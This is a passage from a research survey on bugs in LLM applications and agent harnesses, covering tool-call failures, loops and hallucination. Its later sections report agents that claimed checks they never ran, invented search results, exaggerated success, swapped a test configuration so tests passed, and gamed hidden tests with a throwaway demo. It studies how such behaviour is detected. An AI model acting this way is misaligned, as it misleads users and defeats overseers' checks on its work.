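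These figures measure something different from the counts in issue studies. Shao and colleagues count an application with an incompatible output format once, whether it fails once a day or once a year. But their method catches defects that users never reported. If each of the 320 reports described a separate defect, the researchers found at least 226 of the 546 through their own inspection.

Shao and colleagues gave 1,534 requests to DB-GPT, which turns questions into database queries, and 24% of the resulting queries had syntax errors that the database could not parse. The application displayed a general error message and did not try to repair the query. Simple rules, or a retry that included the database's error message, could have fixed only 26.9% of the faulty queries, or roughly 100 of 370.

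### Testing a prompt after a change

*A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* (2025) lists untested prompt changes among its defects because they can break something that used to work. Software developers usually guard against this with regression tests, which rerun old cases after each change. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed set of important cases that runs automatically whenever the model version, prompt template or retrieval method changes. The tests check for broken constraints, such as a new factual error, and do not require identical text.

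Random variation makes the results hard to interpret. Suppose a prompt produces a usable reply 95% of the time and the test set has 50 cases. Even if nothing has changed, the chance of at least one failure is:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.92

A developer who treated every failed case as a regression would get a false alarm on nine runs out of ten. Looking only at the overall average would miss some real regressions, since a complete failure on a few questions in Finnish would hardly change it. *CASPER* (2026) therefore tests groups of related cases on which the model should perform about equally well. A fall from 95% to 60% in one group is much better evidence of a regression than a single bad reply, though each group still needs enough cases.

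### Have enforced formats reduced parsing failures?

Instead of asking the model for JSON, developers can use constrained decoding to make other output impossible. At each step, it rules out every token that would break a given schema, which is a formal description of the fields and their types. If the schema requires a number after "price", the model can't produce a quotation mark there. *Less Is More* (2026) describes schema-constrained JSON as a standard feature of the major LLM services.

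In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) gave five small models 14 tasks each. Without constrained decoding, 8 of the 70 replies broke the schema, but none did with either of two constraint programs. The content also improved, because many of the errors had been values like "4.98" in quotation marks where the schema required a number.

Other errors remained. One task required both a web search and an email, but the smallest model's reply included only the search, with or without constraints. The schema allowed a single action, so the reply was valid. Another model's reply included both, but the body of the email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." A program would have sent that email without raising an error.

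Studies disagree about the drawbacks of constraining a model's output. One constraint program slowed Chavan's models by less than 4%, while the other slowed most of them by 9 to 13% and took several seconds to prepare each schema. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) reports large delays on mathematics problems and, in several settings, substantially worse performance. The two studies used different models and tasks, so developers probably need to measure the effect in their own applications.

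It is less certain whether enforced formats have reduced parsing failures in real projects. Codex and Gemini CLI had few template conflicts, and none involved a crash. Enforced formats could explain this, but it could be explained equally well by the companies matching their tools to their models in other ways. Chen and colleagues don't give their counts by year, so they can't show whether reports fell as enforced formats spread.

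Many programs still put the schema in the prompt and check the reply afterwards, partly because services differ in which rules they can enforce. JSON Schema, the usual language for such descriptions, cannot express a rule that one field must equal the number of items in another. In Verma's results for this approach without enforcement, 1,126 of 3,997 attempts failed (28.2%), but Haiku 4.5 produced 878 of those failures. Failure rates for individual models ranged from 3.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 66.1% for Haiku.

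Code fences were the main symptom in 681 of the failures. Verma removed the fences, which a program can do easily, but only 327 of those replies (48%) were then valid. Nearly all the others contained text too long for its field.

Retries repaired most failures. The program returned the error message to the model and allowed up to three more attempts. With these retries, 948 of 973 runs finished. Haiku needed an average of 9.4 attempts per completed run, compared with a minimum of three. In the 24 Haiku runs that never finished, the first reply had both a code fence and an overlong field, but the program reported only that the JSON was unreadable. Most of these runs had one attempt left by the time the model had removed the fence and the program could report the field's length.

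## Failed tool calls and endless loops in agents

A reply that the harness can parse may still contain a tool call that doesn't work. CrewAI lets one agent ask another a question through a tool called `ask_question`. In CrewAI issue 668, which Chen and colleagues describe, the model called this tool but left out `coworker`, the argument (input value) that names the agent to ask. The harness set the missing argument to `None`, Python's empty value, and ran the tool anyway. The tool's code then tried to check how the name began, and the user got the error "'NoneType' object has no attribute 'startswith'" instead of an answer.

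The model made a mistake, but the harness could have detected the missing name before running the tool. Users shared workarounds in the issue, but these worked for only some people.

### Bugs that need both a particular reply and a harness that mishandles it

Issue 668 is one of the agent-reactive bugs that Chen and colleagues collected. It occurs when the model's reply omits the coworker's name and the harness runs the tool anyway. If the model includes the name on the next run, the same code will work. The agent loop creates many opportunities for such bugs because the harness acts on a new reply at every pass, and its programmers can't predict the replies.

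A tool call can go wrong even when the model's reply is correct. In Gemini CLI issue 3037, the model wrote a commit message that contained backticks, which programmers often put around pieces of code. The harness passed the message to the shell, the program that runs typed commands. The shell treated the text between the backticks as a command, so that text disappeared from the message.

In Codex issue 4337, the model ran an ordinary command that started a second process and then took too long. The harness stopped the main process but not the second one, which held the output channel open. The harness kept waiting for the output to end, so Codex stayed in its "working" state.

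The failure in Codex issue 13491 depends more on the model. One agent started a sub-agent and gave it a copy of the whole conversation, followed by a message telling it to treat the next user message as its own task. The sub-agent ignored that message, took the copied conversation as its instructions and tried to start sub-agents itself. A model that obeyed the message would have avoided the problem. A harness that copied less of the conversation or didn't let sub-agents start others would probably have avoided it too.

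Agent-reactive bugs made up 8.4% of the 3,037 well-discussed issues. Their share was 7.5% in Gemini CLI, 8.5% in Codex, 8.6% in LangChain and 11.0% in CrewAI. The other 2,782 issues did not depend on a particular reply. They included network failures and interrupted data streams, which can affect any program that uses an online service.

### The same mistake in different harnesses

Unexpected tool arguments triggered 62 of the 255 agent-reactive bugs. In these cases the model called a real tool, but an argument was missing, had the wrong type or format, or contained something the harness could not handle. The symptoms users saw depended largely on the project.

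| Project | Crash | Retry loop | Error text in the output | Silent error | Hang | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LangChain | 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| Gemini CLI | 7 | 13 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 29 |
| CrewAI | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Codex | 0 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 14 |
| Total | 19 | 19 | 14 | 9 | 1 | 62 |

According to Chen and colleagues, LangChain often passes a tool's exception to the calling program, which stops if the developer has not written code to catch it. CrewAI often presents the raw Python error as if it were the tool's output, as in issue 668. Gemini CLI often returns the error to the model and lets it try again.

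Retrying a failed tool call can produce a loop. In Gemini CLI issue 5629, a user asked for a change to a file. The editing tool replaces one piece of text with another, and the model has to supply the old text exactly as it appears in the file. The model's version did not match anything, so the tool reported "0 occurrences found". The agent repeatedly reread the file, made the same kind of mistake and received the same error until it reached its step limit or the user closed the session.

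The tool correctly rejected the call, since guessing which text to match could have damaged the file. But the error message indicated only that the text was absent. If the model's text differed from the file's by a few spaces, a message showing the closest match would probably have been more useful.

The 13 loops don't show that Gemini CLI's approach is worse than LangChain's. When the model corrects its argument on the second attempt, the user has nothing to report, so the tracker contains only the retries that failed. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of correcting a bad argument on each attempt. The chance that it succeeds within three retries is:

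1 − 0.3³ = 0.973

A harness that stopped at the first error would turn all of these recoverable mistakes into failures. But the calculation assumes that attempts are independent. In issue 5629, the agent kept making the same kind of mistake, so fifty more attempts might not have helped.

### Stopping an agent that makes no progress

Retry loops were the symptom in 33 of the 255 agent-reactive bugs, and 29 of those were in the two coding tools. Unexpected tool arguments triggered 19 of the loops, and ignored instructions triggered 8. Loops cost money because each call resends the session history, which was about 119,000 tokens for a typical model call in the TraceLab coding sessions. At that size, an agent that repeated a file read and a failed edit 20 times would make 40 calls and send nearly 5 million tokens, although most would qualify for the lower price of cached input. The failed attempts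 also stay in the context, where they can affect later work.

A step limit eventually ends every loop, but it also ends long tasks that are going well. The harness can instead check for repeated actions. Chen and colleagues point out that this is easy when the agent makes exactly the same call each time, but difficult when it makes slightly different calls with the same effect. Repetition isn't always a fault. An agent may run the same tests after every edit, as a programmer would, so the harness also has to check whether anything has changed between calls.

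Systems with several agents have more ways to keep running when they should stop. Rehman and colleagues cite a report from PraisonAI, a multi-agent framework, in which the agents repeated their tasks and the step that should have combined their results never ran. In a report from AutoGen, another framework, the receiving agent ended the conversation but the program kept running. These systems can also stop too early. In Flowise, a visual tool for building them, a chain of agents stopped after the first one.

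An agent can also get stuck without repeating an action. In Gemini CLI issue 13292, the number of tool results in a long session's history no longer matched the number of tool calls, and Google's service rejected the request. Every later prompt produced the same error, presumably because the harness sent the faulty history each time. Chen and colleagues count this as a crash because the user could not continue the session, even though the program was still running.

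Loops are a small share of reported failures in broader collections. Zhang and colleagues attributed 29 of 3,864 bugs in coding tools (0.8%) to infinite loops or recursion, in which a process keeps starting itself again. The share in the agent-reactive collection is much higher (12.9%) because that collection leaves out most other kinds of bug. The 33 retry loops make up 1.1% of all 3,037 issues examined.

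### What breaks in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI

Zhang and colleagues looked for the cause of every bug they collected, whether or not it depended on the model's reply.

| Cause | Claude Code | Gemini CLI | Codex | Total | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| API and integration errors | 495 | 49 | 282 | 826 | 21.4% |
| Configuration and setup | 437 | 41 | 135 | 613 | 15.9% |
| User interaction and interface | 232 | 61 | 137 | 430 | 11.1% |
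| Environment and platform | 231 | 43 | 130 | 404 | 10.5% |
| Model behaviour | 159 | 43 | 183 | 385 | 10.0% |
| Performance and resource limits | 200 | 21 | 92 | 313 | 8.1% |
| Running and parsing commands | 180 | 18 | 64 | 262 | 6.8% |
| State and context | 171 | 17 | 65 | 253 | 6.5% |
| Code and file handling | 145 | 26 | 47 | 218 | 5.6% |
| Permissions and security | 93 | 10 | 57 | 160 | 4.1% |
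| Total | 2,343 | 329 | 1,192 | 3,864 | 100% |

The API and integration errors included 325 requests with the wrong structure or invalid values, 242 problems with keys and logins, and 103 network problems. The rest involved third-party services or malformed input. Configuration problems included wrong file paths, missing environment variables (settings that a program reads from the operating system) and failed updates.

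The model-behaviour category includes some bugs that aren't faults in the model's behaviour. In 80 cases the tool misidentified the available models or the features of a user's subscription, and in 16 a content filter interfered with the task. The remaining 289, or 7.5% of all the bugs, are ignored instructions (145), incorrect output (122) and references to features that don't exist (22).

Even so, 10.0% probably understates how often the model is at fault. Zhang and colleagues excluded occasional wrong answers, and they suggest that developers report failures that stop their work but tolerate or correct poor output. Their figures are good evidence that most bug reports for these tools come from ordinary software problems, but not that models rarely make mistakes.

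The share of bugs attributed to model behaviour was 15.4% in Codex, 13.1% in Gemini CLI and 6.8% in Claude Code. Claude Code had the largest share of configuration problems, at 18.7%. Differences between the models could explain part of this variation, but so could the way each project labels bugs, because the collection started from those labels.

The most common symptoms were failed communication with a server (708 bugs, 18.3%), problems with the terminal's display or keyboard input (542, 14.0%) and commands that did not run properly (492, 12.7%). In 216 of the command bugs, the command hung or timed out. Another 281 bugs involved incorrect changes to code and files, and 271 involved misleading or unwanted model output.

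Zhang and colleagues placed 1,455 bugs in the part of the harness that manages tools and APIs, and 963 in the part that runs commands. Together these two parts contain 63% of the bugs. The part that handles communication with the model and plans its work contains only 246. In Codex issue 593, for example, the tool displayed a code change instead of applying it to the file. The researchers inferred each bug's location from the report and any code in it, without reproducing the failure, so the boundaries between neighbouring parts are uncertain.

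### How other studies of agent bugs compare

*When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon and colleagues, 2026) examines programs that developers build with agent frameworks and excludes the frameworks' own repositories. It labels 1,268 posts and code samples from GitHub, Stack Overflow and Hugging Face's forums. *An Empirical Study of Bugs in Modern LLM Agent Frameworks* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines the frameworks themselves and classifies 998 bug reports from the CrewAI and LangChain repositories.

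| Study | Collection | Largest category | Crashes | Loops |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Chen and colleagues | 255 agent-reactive bugs | Ignored instructions, 26.3% | 27.8% | 12.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3,864 bugs in coding tools | API and integration errors, 21.4% | No such category | 0.8% |
| Islam and colleagues | 951 Stack Overflow posts | Logic bugs, 22.6% | 60.6% | 0.9% |
| Islam and colleagues | Issues and fixes on GitHub | Logic bugs, 30.2% | 47.0% | 0.5% |
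| Zhu, Wu and colleagues | 998 bugs in two frameworks | API misuse, 33.0% | 10.0% | No such category |
| Rehman and colleagues | 944 multi-agent issues | Orchestration and execution, 22.0% | No such category | Counted under orchestration |

Among bugs whose effect Islam and colleagues could determine, crashes make up 64% on GitHub and 65% on Stack Overflow. The crash rates they report for all bugs differ more because they could not determine the effect of 27.0% of the GitHub bugs, compared with 6.6% on Stack Overflow. For many of those GitHub bugs, they had only a short commit message. They kept only Stack Overflow posts with code and enough information about the problem, which may overrepresent crashes.

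About two-thirds of the endless loops in the study came from the agent's planning component, which decides what to do next. This is only a weak guide to the cause of a loop, because endless loops made up 0.9% of the 951 posts, or about nine cases.

The 10.0% crash rate in the study by Zhu, Wu and colleagues is harder to explain. Chen and colleagues took their framework bugs from the same two projects and classed 46 of 83 (55%) as crashes. The two studies define crashes similarly, and both include a program that can no longer continue. Agent-reactive bugs may cause crashes more often than other bugs, because an unexpected reply can break a parser. Labelling probably matters too. Zhu, Wu and colleagues put 781 of the 998 bugs under "functional error", which includes any agent that "fails to complete tasks reliably", so a labeller could put many exceptions there.

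API misuse, the leading cause in Zhu, Wu and colleagues' study, raises a similar problem. It covers developers' misunderstandings of how the framework works and accounts for 329 of the 998 bugs. Islam and colleagues attributed only 14.5% of their Stack Overflow bugs and 11.6% of their GitHub bugs to it. Misuse should be more common among people asking for help than in a framework's own bug reports, so the two studies probably use the term differently. Zhu, Wu and colleagues also relied heavily on the projects' labels. They removed only 12 of 1,010 issues labelled as bugs, whereas the older study by Herzig and others found that a third of such labels were wrong.

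Incompatible APIs were the second-largest cause in the framework study, accounting for 223 of the 998 bugs (22.3%). These bugs typically arose when a new version of the framework changed how it ran tools or workflows and broke agents written for the old one. Another 75 came from documentation that no longer matched the software. Of all the bugs, 882 appeared while an agent was carrying out its task and only 36 while it was starting.

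Rehman and colleagues read 944 issues, of which 22.0% concerned orchestration and execution, meaning how a system divides work between agents and controls the order of steps. The largest subtypes were failed coordination or handoffs (62 issues) and steps that ran in the wrong order (40). Memory and state accounted for 14.7% of the issues and tools for 9.2%. In 41 of the tool issues, a tool failed while running, and in 28, an agent called a tool incorrectly.

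The orchestration and tool categories overlap. In CrewAI issue 2606, a managing agent passed structured data to a delegation tool that accepted only text. The paper cites this issue as an orchestration problem in its introduction and as a tool problem in its results. Agents often delegate through tool calls, so many other issues could fit either category, and the 9.2% may be too low.

Project labels give a rougher estimate. In the eight frameworks Liu and colleagues studied, 1,049 of 10,813 closed issues (9.7%) had a label about agents, which could concern coordination, planning, chat history or tool use. Among issues with any label, the share was 12.3%. These labels also cover requests and questions, so neither percentage is a failure rate.

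All these studies sort failures mainly by what went wrong in the software. Chen and colleagues list the framework study and a taxonomy of agent faults by Shah and others among the studies that often trace failures to outdated APIs and bad configuration. Sorting by software fault works for most of the issues, but a missing `coworker` argument has one cause in the model and another in the harness, and someone has to decide which to fix.

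### Should developers repair the harness or the model?

Users mostly want changes to the harness. In 114 of the 255 agent-reactive bugs, a user wrote a pull request that changed the harness, and in another 54, users complained about the harness, either alone or along with the model. Users blamed the model alone in only 7 bugs. In the remaining 80, they described the problem without taking a position.

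Developers merged a change to the harness for 62 bugs and blamed the model for 39. They responded to 116 without deciding where the fix belonged, for example by asking for more information or closing a pull request, and did not respond to 38. Users had written pull requests for 114 of the bugs. Developers merged a change for 43 of those and blamed the model for 4.

Users and developers openly disagreed in only 19 of the 255 cases (7%), where users asked for a change to the harness and developers said the problem was in the model. Ten of those cases concerned ignored instructions. Far more often, the discussion didn't lead to a decision.

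Codex issue 5807, in which the agent overwrote a user's edits, is one of the open disagreements. The user wanted the harness to record each file's version and check it before applying a change. The case for this is strong because ordinary code can compare versions the same way every time, whatever the model does, and a developer can test it without calling a model. Users also can't retrain OpenAI's model, but they can propose changes to the harness, whose code is public.

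Chen and colleagues report no further explanation from the developer, whose team had already tried a version check, but such a check could still let an agent delete a user's changes. Suppose the agent reads a file, the user adds three lines, and the agent then submits an edit based on the old version. The check blocks the edit. The agent reads the new version, treats the three lines as a mistake and submits an edit that deletes them. This edit passes because the agent has now read the latest version. The check prevents accidental overwriting, but the model still has to identify the lines as the user's and keep them.

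That is a reason to improve the model as well as keep the check, since a blocked edit at least lets the harness ask the user. Frequent interruptions could be annoying, though, because formatting tools and tests also change files while an agent works.

In a similar case, Codex issue 10828, the agent said it was continuing and would return when it had finished, but its turn had already ended and it did no more work. A user suggested that Codex notify people whenever a run stops unexpectedly. The developer replied that there was little to do except train the model better. The harness can detect that a turn has ended, but to detect that the ending was unexpected, it would have to compare what the agent said it would do with what it did, and a simple program can't do that reliably. Still, with a plain notice that the agent had stopped, the user would have known not to wait.

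The kind of bug appears to affect which repairs developers accept.

| Trigger | Bugs | From LangChain or CrewAI | Harness change merged | Model blamed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ignored instructions | 67 | 7 | 11 | 22 |
| Unexpected tool arguments | 62 | 19 | 22 | 5 |
| Message template conflict | 49 | 39 | 18 | 5 |
| Valid action that the harness mishandles | 23 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Fabricated statement | 20 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
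| Empty response | 12 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Context overflow | 11 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Invented tool or argument name | 11 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 255 | 83 | 62 | 39 |

A program can check a tool argument more easily than it can check whether an agent followed an instruction. After Gemini CLI issue 533, for example, developers made the file-reading tool reject calls with no file path. Such checks are harder to write when only a sentence in the tool's description explains what an argument should contain. Still, the greater ease of checking arguments could explain why developers merged changes for 35% of the argument failures but only 16% of the ignored instructions.

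But how Chen and colleagues chose their issues could produce much of the same pattern. Their engagement filter required a linked pull request for LangChain and CrewAI issues but not for coding-tool issues. Reports of ignored instructions come mostly from the coding tools, so most of them could be included without a pull request. The filter probably also raises the number of bugs with pull requests from users.

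In the 23 cases where the harness mishandled a valid action, developers never blamed the model, but they merged a linked change for only two. All 23 came from Codex and Gemini CLI, where linked pull requests are rare, so some of the bugs may have been fixed without one. The absence of a merged pull request is therefore poor evidence that developers rejected a repair. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (2026) avoids this uncertainty by including only fixed bugs, 409 of them across five frameworks, but this excludes unresolved disputes.

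Chen and colleagues recommend tests that save the model's reply and replay it. For CrewAI issue 668, a developer could give the harness the saved call with no `coworker` and check that it prompts the model for the missing name. The test would give the same result every time without running a model. A single saved reply cannot show how often the model leaves the name out, which the developer would need to know to decide whether the model also needs work.

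## Hallucinated and silently wrong output

Hallucination is probably the best-known failure of LLMs, but issue trackers contain few reports of it. Developers can test how a harness handles a missing tool argument because they know the correct behaviour in advance, but the harness has no basis for rejecting a fluent reply that contains a false statement. The user may not notice the error either.

Wang and colleagues call hallucination a significant challenge for developers, but they found "limited evidence" of it in their topics. They suggest this is because people use GitHub to discuss development and complain about factual errors elsewhere, such as on forums.

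The method could also have hidden some reports. BERTopic would have little basis for grouping reports of false answers, since one may be about a song and another about a tax rule. Keeping only nouns and verbs would also have removed adjectives such as "wrong", "false" and "incorrect". The verb "hallucinate" would remain, but not everyone who reports a false answer uses it.

A rare problem might not form a topic. Zhang and colleagues attributed 22 of 3,864 bugs in coding tools to references to features that don't exist. At that rate, the 26,650 bug reports in the topic model would include about 150 such cases, less than half the 367 reports in one of the smaller topics that Wang and colleagues describe.

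### Invented content and visibly broken output

Wrong output is much more common in some other counts.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Count | Share |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Zhang and colleagues | Invented features (cause) | 22 of 3,864 | 0.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Incorrect output (cause) | 122 of 3,864 | 3.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Actions claimed but not performed (symptom) | 45 of 3,864 | 1.2% |
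| Zhang and colleagues | Misleading or incorrect model output (symptom) | 164 of 3,864 | 4.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | Invented tool or argument names | 11 of 255 | 4.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | Fabricated statements | 20 of 255 | 7.8% |
| Chen and colleagues | Silent errors of every kind | 108 of 255 | 42.4% |
| Banyongrakkul and colleagues | Poor model output | 106 of 915 | 11.6% |
| Yu and colleagues | Incorrect functionality | 239 of 705 | 33.9% |

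Much of the gap comes from definitions. Zhang and colleagues left out occasional wrong answers because a model's inherent inaccuracies "could not essentially be a bug" and because users rarely report them, so their low count doesn't show that these errors are rare. The study also required a bug label, which maintainers may never add if they regard invented answers as a limitation of the model.

Even within their collection, the count depends on whether bugs are grouped by symptom or by cause. In 45 bugs, the tool reported doing something it had not done, about twice the number of bugs they attributed to invented features. They presumably assigned many of the 45 to other causes, such as ignored instructions or incorrect output.

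Most of the wrong output that Yu and colleagues counted was visibly broken. It included 94 cases of nonsensical or garbled text, 46 of repetition, 28 of mishandled special tokens, 19 of incomplete replies and 15 of ignored instructions. In another 6 cases, the model did not enter its reasoning mode correctly. None of these categories covers fluent but false statements.

Poor output was the largest of the 32 sub-themes that Banyongrakkul and colleagues identified, but many of these complaints concerned image and video models. Users reported blank pictures, distortions and glitches, and some complaints about text concerned formatting. A blank picture is easier to notice than an invented song, which a user has to look up to discover that it doesn't exist.

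Silent errors are the most common symptom in the collection by Chen and colleagues. Ignored instructions caused half of the 108 silent errors, and fabricated statements caused only 18. Silent errors ranged from 11% of bugs in LangChain to 68% in Codex. Most of LangChain's bugs were crashes (37 of 47), so a strict parser may have stopped some bad replies before they could become silent errors.

Made-up tool and argument names are easier to catch than made-up facts. Of the 11 cases in which a model invented a tool or argument name, six caused crashes, three put an error message in the output, one caused a loop and one caused a hang, so none was silent. The harness can check a name against its list of real tools and reject it. It has no such list for statements about the world, and 18 of the 20 fabricated statements raised no error.

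### The checks that never happened

Chen and colleagues describe Codex issue 6562, in which the agent claimed to have checked its work by running `pnpm dev` (which usually starts a web project's development server), opening the browser's DevTools panel, clearing the network log and observing the contents of a request. The user had never given the agent access to the necessary tools, and the harness had no record of the calls.

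The reply alone could not expose the fabrication, because an agent that had done the work could have written the same words. But each claimed step should have left a record:

| Claimed step | Record to look for |
|---|---|
| Running `pnpm dev` | A command in the tool-call log, followed by the server's start-up messages |
| Opening DevTools | A call to a browser tool, and permission to use it |
| Clearing the network log | Another browser call, after the panel opened |
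| Observing the request | A tool result that contains the request's contents |

The tool-call log and the permission settings were enough to detect the fabrication in this case. A missing log entry is good evidence of fabrication if the harness records every call. The settings provide a second check because the agent could not have used a browser it had no access to.

In a similar case, CrewAI issue 3154, an agent with a web search tool returned what looked like search results without ever running the tool. This may be even harder to notice than a false progress report, because the user receives the kind of content they asked for. A developer could again detect the problem by checking the log, where a real search would have left a tool call and a result.

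### How often agents' reports are wrong

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, looked for false claims whether or not anyone had complained about the work. They sampled sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents, and checked 435 of the agents' reports against the earlier messages and tool records. Of these, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that the records contradicted or did not support. Allowing for sampling error alone, the rate is probably between 33% and 42%. Fifty-seven reports contained three or more such claims.

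This rate is much higher than any rate of fabrication in the trackers, but it covers more than fabrication. An unsupported claim may be true, and most unfaithful claims in the study exaggerated work that the agent had done. Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. Of these, 235 (69.3%) overstated the success of the work, while only 13 (3.8%) misreported which actions the agent had taken or when.

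In one case, a user reported missing database tables. The agent added code to create them and said this ensured the tables would exist, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. The new code called a routine that discarded every database command because each piece of text it received began with a comment.

Agents may rarely invent test runs outright. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports an experiment in which Claude Code and Codex ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps with readable tool calls. A few of the agents' reports were still exaggerated, including two that claimed completion although none of the hidden tests passed. These were also programming tasks with tests to run, whereas checking a web page by hand, as in issue 6562, leaves more room for invention.

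We have no reliable rate for how often coding agents in general make false claims about verification. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) examined eight models but gives no overall rate, because most of the claims remained unaudited or unresolved.

### From a wrong answer to an issue

Users report a wrong answer in an issue tracker only if they notice it, blame the software, can reproduce it and believe somebody could fix it.

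Users usually have to do some work to notice wrong output. The user with the missing tables found the mistake by restarting the server, and a user who had trusted the report might not have found it until much later.

Users who do notice wrong output may blame their own prompt or accept occasional mistakes as part of using an LLM. They may also complain directly to the company. In October 2025, OpenAI expanded the feedback command in Codex so that staff could trace a reported conversation to the hardware that had run it, according to *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025). Complaints sent this way may not appear on GitHub.

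The problem can be hard to reproduce because, as Chen and colleagues point out, it may depend on a long conversation, the state of the user's files and a particular reply from the model. Users may also doubt that a report will achieve much. Developers merged a change to the harness for only 1 of the 20 fabricated statements.

Users may find it easier to correct the agent directly than to write a report. In the conversations that Yang and colleagues followed, dealing with a false claim took a median of three user messages and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time, excluding the user's reading and typing time.

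Suppose an application gives users 10,000 wrong answers and crashes 1,000 times. The percentages below are invented to illustrate how the four steps can reduce these counts.

| Step | Wrong answers that pass | Remaining | Crashes that pass | Remaining |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | | 10,000 | | 1,000 |
| The user notices | 30% | 3,000 | 100% | 1,000 |
| The user blames the software | 30% | 900 | 80% | 800 |
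| The user can reproduce it | 20% | 180 | 75% | 600 |
| The user thinks it fixable and reports it | 10% | 18 | 50% | 300 |

The tracker would contain about 17 times as many reports of crashes as of wrong answers, even though wrong answers occurred ten times as often. Researchers' filters could reduce the count further. Chen and colleagues kept 27% of eligible issues when they filtered for engagement, and at that rate about 5 of the 18 would remain.

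Nobody can reverse this calculation to estimate the true number of wrong answers, because the result is too sensitive to the percentages. Doubling each of the four percentages for wrong answers would raise the number of wrong answers users report from 18 to 288.

The steps also make some hallucinations more likely to be reported than others. If a coding tool always recommends the same nonexistent setting, many users will notice and developers can easily reproduce the problem. A false sentence that appears once in a long summary is much less likely to be reported, even if such sentences are more common overall.

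### Wrong output caused by faulty software

Output can also be wrong because the surrounding software gave the model bad input or interfered with its reply. Users may call this hallucination too, but it needs a different fix.

Tokenizer faults are a common example. In a chat model's training conversations, special tokens mark where each turn begins and ends, and the program has to insert the same tokens into its prompts. If it uses the wrong ones, the model may treat the user's question as part of an earlier answer. If the program fails to detect the token that ends a reply, the model may go on to write the user's next message. Of the 51 tokenizer and text-processing defects that Yu and colleagues found, 37 involved these control tokens, and most of the 51 caused wrong output rather than crashes.

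These faults are easier to test for than errors in a model's knowledge, because each conversation has a correct sequence of tokens. Llama 3's repository includes tests that check the special tokens without running the model.

In that study, incompatible software and bad settings each caused more of the wrong output than tokenizers did. Yu and colleagues assigned a cause to each of the 239 cases, but they had no category for a correctly installed model that makes a mistake. The study therefore can't show how often models are wrong when the software around them works.

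Retrieval faults can produce answers that look like hallucinations. Suppose an employee asks a company's chatbot how many days of leave they have. The search returns last year's policy, which allowed 20 days, and the chatbot answers "20", although the current policy allows 25. The model reported its source accurately, so a more accurate model would probably give the same answer. A developer can find the fault by reading the retrieved passages. Such faults seem widespread, since Shao and colleagues found imprecise retrieval in 45 of the 100 applications they inspected.

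When the model runs on a company's computers, users can't make most of these checks. After complaints in autumn 2025 that Codex had got worse, OpenAI assigned a team to investigate. Tibo reports that the team found several smaller problems but no single large one. A bug in OpenAI's constrained sampling, a form of constrained decoding, sometimes made Codex switch languages in the middle of an answer, for example from English to Korean. It affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. In tests, Codex also performed slightly worse after repeated compaction and on some older hardware, which the team removed from service.

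A user who saw the Korean sentence could reasonably have blamed the model. OpenAI needed access to its sampling code to find the cause, and internal records to link other complaints to particular hardware.

### Testing without a known right answer

In software testing, a "test oracle" is a way to decide whether an output is correct. Testers need hardly any oracle to recognize a crash as a failure, because the program was not supposed to stop. A summary of a long document is much harder to judge, because many summaries would be acceptable and a single false sentence can make an otherwise good one misleading.

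Chen and colleagues propose oracles based on traces, the records of what an agent did. These oracles check whether the agent's account matches its actions, which can be done without knowing the right answer to the user's question. Yang and colleagues built such an oracle, FaithDetector, using GPT-6 Astra. It identifies the checkable claims in a report, compares each with the earlier conversation and tool records, and returns a judgement with its evidence.

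The researchers tested it on 2,356 claims that people had already judged. Its published scores imply that about 484 were unfaithful and that it caught 421 of them, with 42 false alarms. When the researchers gave the same model the same records and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it caught about 289 and raised 78 false alarms. So telling the model what kinds of false claim to look for seems to help a great deal, although both tests used conversations from a single collection.

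Some of FaithDetector's false alarms came from requiring too much evidence. In one case, an agent reported that an installation command had created a file. The file had not existed before, the command had succeeded, and the command normally creates that file. FaithDetector still flagged the claim because the agent had not checked that the file was there.

Trace checks also need complete records. Yang and colleagues could not classify 56 of 395 challenged claims because the records did not show the relevant state of the work. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, found that 83% of the systems release their code but only 38% release execution traces and the random seeds needed to repeat a run.

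A program that reads the records can make mistakes too. In the experiment with 288 test runs, the program that read Codex's logs marked a rules file as read in every step, including 36 steps in which the file did not exist. A checker that relied on that program would have accepted a false claim to have read the rules.

An accurate log of passing tests may still not support an agent's claim that its work succeeded. One agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done", but it had sent them to the wrong repository. Another tested a plugin with a simulated service and told the user that the plugin should start normally, but it froze when the user tried it with the real service. A checker that looked only for a successful test would have found one in both cases. *Knowing When to Stop* describes a more extreme case, in which an agent replaced a test configuration file so that the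 tests ran on substitute code and could pass even if the original program was still broken.

Even tests that an agent cannot edit can miss failures. In *Building to the Test* (2026), researchers asked coding agents to write a software library. When the agents could use the results of a hidden test suite, they passed the tests by putting the required behaviour directly into a throwaway demonstration program, while the library was missing or unused. Disabling the library and rerunning the tests would reveal this, because a program that never used the library would still pass.

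## What the time from opening to closing measures

Wang and colleagues measure resolution time, the interval from an issue's opening to its closing, in hours. Banyongrakkul and colleagues measure it in days, so an issue that opens and closes on the same day has a resolution time of zero. Wang and colleagues treat long resolution times as a sign of effort, but they acknowledge that a project's activity and its contributors' availability can also affect resolution time.

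### What happens while an issue is open

Suppose issue 10, the crash in the music recommender, stays open for 29 days. The figures below are invented.

| Phase | Ends when | Days | Hours of work |
|---|---|---:|---:|
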